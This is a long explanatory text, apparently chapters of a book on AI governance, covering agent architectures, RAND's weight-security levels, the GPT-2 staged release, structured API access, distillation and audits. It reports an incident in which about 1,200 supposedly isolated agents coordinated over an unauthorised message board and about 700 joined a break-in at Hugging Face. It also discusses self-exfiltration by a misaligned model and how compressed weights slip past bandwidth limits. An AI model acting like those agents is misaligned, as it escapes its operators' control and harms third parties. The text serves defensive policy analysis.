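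Drexler accepts that services may together start to behave like an unplanned agent, and says that the conditions for avoiding this need more study. He argues that developers will learn which arrangements cause trouble, and that fixing a system of stable parts is easier than confining an agent that rewrites itself. His argument seems right for faults that appear gradually, but this approach offers less protection against a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

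The checks can also fail. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 proposed molecules are good, and the predictor approves all of them but also 1% of the other 99,000. It will pass 990 bad molecules, nearly half of its list. A second predictor with the same error rate would cut the 990 to about 10, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If both predictors learned from the same faulty data, most of the 990 could get through.

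The people at the end are not independent either if they simply trust the software. Gwern expects users to check less as a tool proves reliable, until they approve whatever it suggests. A summary might also leave out the most important drawback. Drexler proposes using several differently built systems to criticise one another's work, since he believes collusion among them is fragile and easy to disrupt. This helps, but someone has to make sure the systems really are built differently.

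### The agents on sale in late 2026

The general-purpose agents that companies sell also have several parts. Ordinary software connects a language model to a browser, files and other programs, and filters may check inputs and outputs. But that one opaque, general model interprets the request, makes the plan, chooses the tools and often judges whether the work is finished. It is usually the most capable part of the system, whereas Aguirre would keep every opaque part much less capable than the system as a whole.

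A company could use such an agent for the antibiotic project. It would probably be quicker to set up, and it could deal with unforeseen problems. But the same model could read the laboratory's email, change the search and write the summary that the scientists rely on. If it made a mistake or pursued the wrong goal, the error could affect all these steps at once. It would help if the agent had to ask the scientists for permission before each order, though they would be relying on the agent's account of the order to judge it.

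In the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of general agents departed far from its operators' plan. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that controls at the boundaries need testing while all the parts are running together. It does not refute Drexler's proposal, which relies on narrow components rather than general agents.

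### Who sets the limits

The tool proposals would give considerable power to whoever decides what counts as a tool. Under Aguirre's plan, a government agency, or an auditor it accredits, would approve a developer's case for lighter liability. National authorities would license the more dangerous systems, and an international agency could raise or lower the computing limits. Specialised chips could enforce some of the rules, because they would stop working unless a "governor" renewed their permission. By default the governor would be the company that sells the chips, though the design could require signatures from several parties.

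The definitions leave room for judgement. "Weak" means roughly below human expert level at the intended tasks, and "narrow" means a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules, although it is narrow and passive, because its subject is dangerous. He expects non-profits, government agencies and groups of companies to help develop the standards. Large developers could use their role in this to favour designs they already sell, and a small rival might struggle to pay for the audits.

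*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, recognises the danger of concentrated power but rejects open weights as the main answer because users can remove the safeguards. It proposes public and non-profit developers, public funds that own shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. These measures would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but they would not by themselves give the public a say in which systems get a licence.

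The owner of an approved system also keeps considerable power over it. In the antibiotic project, the company can change the toxicity limit, although the search model cannot. If the company reversed the test and kept the most poisonous molecules, every part could still work as designed. A certificate would prevent this only if it covered the purpose and settings of the whole system and an inspector returned to check them.

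## Guarding the weights: RAND's five security levels and their use by AI companies

The boxes and divided systems described so far control only the copy of a model that their operator runs. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model on other hardware, without the supervisor, the filters or the human approvals. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines how to prevent such a theft. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists, and described five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one before.

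### Why the weights are the asset to guard

Training a leading model takes data, clever methods and a great deal of computing power, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid these costs. The thief would need only enough hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers fit together), which they might be able to infer from the weights. RAND puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

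The weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. The file is very large, and few people need access to all of it, because staff can use the model through software without copying the weights. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize the model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the same approach to research know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Guarding the weights would not stop a rival from using that know-how, though the rival would still have to pay for training. Nor does it stop distillation, in which another model is trained on the original's outputs, and it is pointless once a developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does.

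RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Because weights can leak without a break-in, these cases are little evidence of how well a determined company can resist one.

### The five levels

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. The table lists only some of what RAND recommends.

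| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, records of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, approval by several people, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
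| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, specialised hardware for outside connections, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. Many of the experts considered this an important next step, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

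A company's security level depends on its weakest point. RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery, and strong protection against one does not make up for neglecting another. For example, securing one copy of the weights is no use if somebody has left a second copy on an ordinary server.

RAND says that systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but only that a system at SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The higher levels are therefore informed estimates, and nobody has shown publicly that a system built to them would stop the attackers it is designed to stop.

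### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them makes them harder to steal. Anthropic described such limits, which it calls "egress bandwidth controls", in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3" protections, the third level on its own safety scale. Unusually heavy traffic can alert the security team, which can then block the transfer. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker who had already broken in would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

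The time needed to move a model is

t = 8 · N · b / (c · r)

where N is the number of weights, b the bytes used for each, c the factor by which compression shrinks the file, and r the rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Size of the file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
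|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Compressed 16 times | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Compressed 100 times | 2.7 minutes | 1.9 days |

The compression factors come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies often compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress them much further. The evidence is better for the lower factor. They compressed a small model (about 1.5 billion weights) 16-fold, and its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. The case for 100-fold or more rests partly on signs that larger models are easier to compress, and the main experiments did not test a model close to the size of the one in the table.

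Delaying a theft helps only if someone might notice it in the meantime. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1% and the limit is 1 megabit per second, the thief has a 16% chance of removing the uncompressed 2-terabyte file, but an 89% chance if the file is compressed 16-fold and a 98% chance if it is compressed 100-fold. A company that planned for the uncompressed file could therefore badly overestimate its protection.

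It could restore the 185 days by lowering the limit a hundredfold, to 10 kilobits per second, but its customers also need to receive data. A 500-word page takes about 24,000 bits uncompressed. If each customer reads ten pages a day, 10 kilobits per second can serve about 3,600 customers, and 1 megabit per second about 360,000. A service with 100 million such customers would send out 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the whole model. A simple limit on total outgoing data can't protect the weights of such a service, although it can work well for a research cluster or a storage site.

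This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits, since both sides could be right about different machines. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users.

Two papers suggest ways to reduce the conflict. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking customers' identities and letting a message leave a server only in response to a request. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text usually compresses better than weights, so a company can compress its answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. It also suggests having the most capable models send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. This resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle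 and has a similar drawback, since the weaker model may not be able to turn a few bits of advice into difficult work.

Brown and colleagues tested several defences built into the model and preferred a hidden watermark in the weights. The watermark takes few resources and is reasonably robust, but it only helps investigators trace a model after it has been stolen.

### What companies claim and what they have promised

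AI companies' security scales have similar names to RAND's levels but do not match them exactly. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections comprise more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, and mainly address sophisticated non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 also covers insiders. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, from the threats the standard had to withstand. Anthropic (2026) lists this change as a minor revision. The exception is considerable because a trusted employee may be the easiest way into a company whose other defences are good.

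Anthropic had also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security, but it dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation on its own.

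Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops to improve its security while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a similar summary of the company's position, that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The argument is plausible for a pause in development but weaker for security, because stronger protections guard a company's own model whatever its rivals do, though they may also slow the company down.

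Anthropic promises some security work regardless of what others do, including "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. Its safety roadmap sets target dates of 15 and 30 September for these projects (Anthropic, 2026). It also keeps a commitment to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risks are contained.

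Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, takes an intermediate position on misuse. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says it introduces a "Security Level 2+", which supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. An earlier revision reserved Security Level 4 for models able to fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. A company that sets a requirement for a future model may not meet it yet.

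Governments have so far relied heavily on developers to write their own safety frameworks. METR has published a template for these frameworks that sets RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level. METR (2025) based its November edition partly on the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and on California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of advanced AI. Companies can copy the template, but it does not legally oblige them to reach SL3.

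Outsiders can check very little of this. RAND's levels are not a certification scheme, and RAND considers it difficult and even controversial to judge whether a real system meets one. Google's framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability, according to the same analysis of version 3.1. Anthropic leaves some details out of its public roadmap to avoid revealing too much about its defences to attackers, which is a reasonable precaution but means the public cannot check those details.

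Under the July policy, Anthropic must have an outside expert review its published risk assessment if the assessment covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the assessment and may publish criticism, but they judge the company's written case rather than try to break in. Another outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

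### The cost in speed and staff access

RAND warns that SL4 requires many more sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Its experts disagreed most about measures that would slow work or make it harder for staff to collaborate. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people are allowed to access them, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers experiment on a model without copying it would ease the conflict. At SL5, engineers might have to leave a commercial service broken because the rules forbid connecting an outside device to repair it.

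The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, would put all development of a protected model on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in more isolated "enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. Hardware would limit the data leaving each enclave, and staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted storage devices.

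Companies that spread training across several data centres might find this impossible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites once a day. They leave open whether encryption could secure a long-distance connection well enough to make these transfers unnecessary.

Staff would face five grades of vetting. Those with the most access would be interviewed, closely monitored and subject to restrictions after leaving the company. Even people with the highest clearance could enter the protected areas only in pairs. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start on the buildings and chips years earlier, before knowing whether they would need them.

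These costs would be highest for a company that earns its money from outside customers. The draft mainly concerns a laboratory close to automating AI research, which would get more value from using its model internally than from selling access. It could therefore disconnect the model from the outside world with less commercial damage.

### Can a company reach the top level alone?

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues describe attackers at this level as mounting an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades.

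Vetting employees is probably the hardest part to do privately. A company can interview them and call their references, but it lacks a government's intelligence about foreign agents. The draft treats its five grades as the best private approximation of government clearances and leaves open whether they would be enough. If they are not, companies might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They would also need help from chipmakers, since current commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand physical attack.

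In an early policy statement, Anthropic proposed that AI laboratories cooperate with government in the way banks and other critical industries do. RAND notes that, according to American intelligence assessments, several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt parts of the country's critical infrastructure, which is a reason to doubt that such cooperation would be enough. American intelligence agencies have also suffered severe breaches. State help may be necessary to reach SL5, but it would not guarantee that level of security.

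### The copy that stays inside

Perfectly guarded weights would prevent uncontrolled copies, including any that a misaligned model tried to make of itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider. Many of the measures that stop a spy, such as limits on outgoing data and approval for all code, would also hinder the model, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

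A model can do harm while its weights stay in place, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A person can also misuse a model without obtaining its weights, for instance by gaining access through a contractor, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the weights are guarded, the owner can shut a dangerous model down because no other copies exist, but the owner still has to notice the danger and act on it.

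It also does not restrain what the owner does with the model. Anthropic's July policy addresses this more directly than most security plans. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends controls that would prevent any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing the rules on use. This is also a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Such records would help only if someone could act on them against the chief executive's wishes.

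### Who gains from secure weights

The current owner gains most from secure weights, since a rival that cannot steal the model has to pay to train its own. The advantage would be greatest for the kind of laboratory the SL5 draft is meant for, which could use an extremely capable research system that nobody outside could copy. Secrecy rules would also let few people inside see how the system was used. Anthropic partly counters this secrecy by promising to show its complete risk assessments to at least 200 employees.

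A government that helps protect the weights also gains power. If it vets staff, it can decide who may work on the model, and if it supplies intelligence or classified contracts, it can attach conditions. Anthropic's policy says that companies bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights, which would give whoever runs the regime influence over how much security each company needs.

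RAND mostly assumes that a state trying to steal weights is a foreign one. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A company there that accepts the state's help could be giving a potential thief detailed knowledge of its defences.

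## GPT-2 and GPT-3: releasing in stages, then serving through an interface

Good security stops other people from taking a model's weights, but the owner still has to decide whether to release them. OpenAI faced that decision in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. AI researchers usually published their models at the time, but OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. In 2020 it kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and let customers use the model only through an interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do the same with their leading models today.

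### Four versions in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but that it could do badly on technical ones and that some of its stories contained errors such as fires burning under water.

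OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore released only the smallest version of the model and withheld the training data and training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build an equivalent model themselves, but expected that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could publish one at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences.

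By May OpenAI was calling the policy "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models one at a time and assessing the effects after each step. It also shared the larger versions early with research partners.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
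| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, which OpenAI reported with the final release. Readers found the 774-million-parameter version clearly more credible than the 355-million one, but the last doubling in size added little, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the largest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, states that many readers in the survey noticed mistakes in the text but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, which suggests why a better model did not make more difference.

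OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Its best detector identified text from the largest version about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 of GPT-2's posts and flag 990 written by people.

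Another partner, a centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's staff watched public forums with a history of disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but almost no concrete plans and no sign of working tools. Most of the discussion seemed to follow the press coverage and had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this method would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public.

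### Other people build the same model

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them were also cautious about releasing their models. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages.

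After the August release, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had no experience in language modelling and put the computing cost at about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to reproduce, which it was not, and that publishing a large model would help researchers detect machine-written text.

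Their replica made OpenAI's last delay largely symbolic. By November other groups had released even larger models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Getting around the delay had also been getting cheaper every month. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), by 2024 anyone could train a model of this class from scratch for about $20.

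### Did the delay achieve anything?

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the computer scientist Mark Riedl noted that secrecy made the work look more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it. Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

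Another defence of the staged release rested more on the precedent it would set than on the model itself. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

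OpenAI reopened the dispute in 2025. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disagreed publicly. According to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he said that nobody had based the decision on expecting a sudden leap, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was fully consistent with the gradual approach. He worried that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

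The lack of visible misuse does not show that the delay worked, since the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The smaller versions are better evidence, because anyone could download and retrain them for months and OpenAI still found no misuse. This suggests that the critics were right about how dangerous GPT-2 was. But OpenAI learned this only by releasing the smaller versions first, so Brundage has a point about the procedure. Clark, who had moved to Anthropic by 2024, concluded more generally that well-founded forecasts of harm would eventually come true, but that people in his field had a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely.

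Staged release also suited GPT-2 unusually well. Its four versions shared one design and differed only in size, so the behaviour of one was a fair guide to the behaviour of the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes small, and doubted that this would hold for OpenAI's later systems. If a new model can do something none of its predecessors could, experience with them may reveal little about the risk.

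### Lending the tool and keeping the file

OpenAI described GPT-3 as more capable than any earlier language model on every benchmark. In June 2020 it began offering the model to approved users through an API, its first commercial product. The first reason it gave was that sales would help pay for its research, and another was safety. VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that an API "feels inherently safer" because OpenAI could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to have harmful uses. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

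The commercial and safety arguments both favoured keeping the weights, so the decision itself reveals little about which mattered more.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a general theory. A model file is information that people can read and copy, but on the right computer it is also a tool. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. Shevlane called this structured access, and he thought it usually worked better than publishing some information about a model and hiding the rest. Microsoft researchers had tried hiding part of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People could not use the chatbot unless they replaced the missing code, and it could then still produce offensive replies.

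Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model, for what purpose, and which of its abilities they can use. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from changing the model or building their own version without the restrictions. A rule against medical diagnosis, for instance, is a control on use, and it does little if a customer can copy the model and remove the rule.

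### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a hospital virologist asks a hosted model how a virus's surface proteins help it enter cells. Her software sends the question with a key that identifies her account. The provider checks the key, and may have asked for proof of identity or a description of her project when she signed up. An input filter, often a smaller AI model, then checks the question for signs of a forbidden request. The filter usually has only the text, so it can't reliably tell whether the question comes from a doctor or from somebody who wants to make the virus more dangerous.

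If the question passes, the model writes an answer on the provider's servers, unless its training leads it to refuse. An output filter checks the answer before the virologist sees it, which catches some harmful answers to questions that looked innocent. The provider can also log the question, the answer and the account, and later search the log for patterns that no single request reveals.

If a user breaks the rules, the provider can limit or close their account. It can also tighten a filter for all its customers at once or withdraw a model. But it cannot revoke answers the model has already given or stop people from passing them on, which is the same objection Shevlane raises to publishing information.

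### Degrees of access and proof of identity

Irene Solaiman, who was first author on the GPT-2 report, later arranged the options for releasing a model on a six-level scale, from complete secrecy to complete openness, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level | What outsiders can get | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a published description | Everything |
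| Gradual or staged | More over time | Only what it has not yet published |
| Hosted | Answers through the developer's own website or app | All further use |
| Cloud or API | Answers inside their own software | All further use |
| Downloadable | The weights | Later versions |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | Later versions |

The staged level differs from the others because it describes a process, which can end at any level of access. GPT-2's staged release ended with downloadable weights. Companies now also use "staged release" to mean giving more people access to a hosted service, and they can withdraw that access.

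A developer may also lose control of the timing of a release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Outside researchers had only those 12 days to study the system before the leak, and Solaiman points out that serious research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months or even years.

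All six levels treat members of the public roughly alike, but the right response to the virologist's question depends on who is asking. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking a user's credentials whenever an answer contains sensitive material. Experts would first sort a field's sensitive topics into categories by risk, and a classifier would compare each output with these categories. Most material would stay open to everybody, while riskier categories would require progressively stronger proof of credentials. If the answer to the virologist's question fell into a high-risk category, the system would check her account for a biosafety certificate. It would show her the answer if it found one, and otherwise ask her to complete the verification first.

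This is a sensible way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Without information about its users, a filter must either refuse many professionals or help a few criminals, and a certificate provides some of that information. However, a certificate shows people's training, not their intentions. The scheme would also favour people whose employers and governments issue the right documents. A capable researcher in a country without a recognised biosafety certificate might get the same refusal as an anonymous stranger. The scheme also depends heavily on the classifier, because users can be asked for a credential only when it flags an answer as sensitive.

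### When the answers train a rival

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, gets around Shevlane's reproduction controls without access to the weights. Developers commonly distill their own models, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions, but object when competitors distill them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which they used for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

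| Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

These figures come from a competitor that also uses them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and request records, and in some cases from what other firms had seen. It describes this evidence but does not publish the records. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as one of violating corporate law, but the statement it quotes alleges only a breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

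Even if the counts are right, they do not measure how much ability the companies copied. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, but distillation can work with very few examples, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could improve a model more than millions of repetitive ones. Anthropic's claim that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models therefore needs more support than a count of exchanges.

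This is difficult to stop because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is roughly 700 per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says a single request may look harmless and that only the pattern across many accounts reveals the purpose. It has built classifiers to find such patterns, and it shares technical indicators of them with other laboratories and cloud companies. It is also looking for ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That sounds hard, because a clear and complete explanation is useful for both purposes.

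Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because the people behind fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Honest students and small firms will bear some of the burden of the extra checks.

### What auditors cannot see

Outside auditors often get the same access as customers, who can only send a model questions and read its answers. That is enough for a customer to judge whether an answer was useful, but auditors have the harder job of finding out whether the model is safe.

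Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights and the calculations inside the model, auditors can search for dangerous inputs much more efficiently, study how the model reaches an answer, and train it further to see whether a dangerous ability is merely hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results, which would help them decide where to look. Auditors could get such access without taking away a copy of the weights, for instance by working in a secure room or through a special interface, under a legal agreement.

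An auditor who can only query a model through an interface can miss rare faults. If the model behaves dangerously in a share q of all requests, an auditor who sends n random test questions will miss the fault with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million and n is 10,000, the auditor has a 99% chance of finding nothing, while a service that answers 10 million requests a day will produce about ten dangerous answers daily. A clever auditor would target likely faults instead of testing at random, but these are difficult to identify without seeing inside the model. Access to the weights would not guarantee success either, since researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model.

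Black-box tests do have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It works for any type of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces evidence of how the system behaves, which a developer's documents cannot provide. That last advantage depends on the auditor testing the same version, with the same filters, that the public uses. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because calling black-box access the minimum doesn't settle when an audit needs more.

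OpenAI gave some outsiders more access in 2019, when it could share a GPT-2 model with a research partner under a legal agreement before the public had it. Developers have since opened other kinds of records. METR's findings on the Hugging Face break-in include counts of the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged, which no customer could have obtained through an API. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 gives certain reviewers a nearly complete version of its risk assessment. Both are closer to outside-the-box access than to an inspection of the weights, and the developer still has a large say in what outsiders see.

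*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that people with early access to a model may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. It recommends audits during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who takes part. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends common rules for granting academics access, so that companies do not simply favour the best-connected universities. Such a board or set of rules would help most if the company could not overrule it.

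### The model inside the company

The interface stands between the model and the company's customers, but the company's own staff can bypass it. They may use a model months before customers do, in versions without the public filters, and may give it access to internal code and computers. Customer login requirements do not control a model already running on those internal systems.

OpenAI has said that, after several incidents, it paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks and then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. Checking each request separately is not enough for such a model, because a series of permitted steps can lead to a result nobody would have permitted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running in a test for OpenAI rather than for a customer.

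A company can also put filters, logs and permissions around its own use, though the customers' interface doesn't require it to. It would have to enforce them against its own engineers, who have deadlines and usually know how to turn them off.

### Who gains from the interface

Serving a model through an interface benefits the provider most. The provider sees what its customers ask, unless it has agreed not to, and it can raise prices, change the rules or end the service. Its records can also reveal a lot about customers. Anthropic, for example, says it traced some of the accounts used for distillation to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Such records help catch cheats, but a provider could learn just as much from them about an honest competitor's plans or a journalist's sources.

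A developer that serves its model through an interface can also choose its customers. By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the GPT-3 interface. That month, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, a right it did not give the applicants, who were waiting for permission to send requests.

Shevlane argues that structured access need not centralise power in technology companies, because a developer could let somebody else decide who gets access, or a government could regulate those decisions. Both are possible, but structured access requires neither. Anthropic itself chose the first users of its cyber-capable model Claude Mythos Preview, while the American government claimed a say over customers in June 2026. Either way, customers depend on somebody's continuing permission. A firm that builds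 its product on downloaded weights, such as DeepSeek's, can keep running the version it has even if the developer later objects.

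## DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

Anyone who downloads a model can keep it, which gives firms a model they can rely on but also lets criminals keep using it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became known for models anyone can download, published rules on 3 December 2026 for deciding when that risk is too great to publish a model's weights. Under these rules, it may sell access to a powerful model through its website and API without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

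### What the developer can no longer do

Suppose a developer discovers two months after releasing a model that it gives useful help with cyberattacks. The developer can block such requests the same day if it hosts the model. But if it has published the weights, it can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch, which attackers have little reason to do.

A downloaded copy also lacks the provider's filters, and further training can undo the model's refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may protect for longer because the model has less dangerous knowledge, although a downloader may be able to train it on the missing material.

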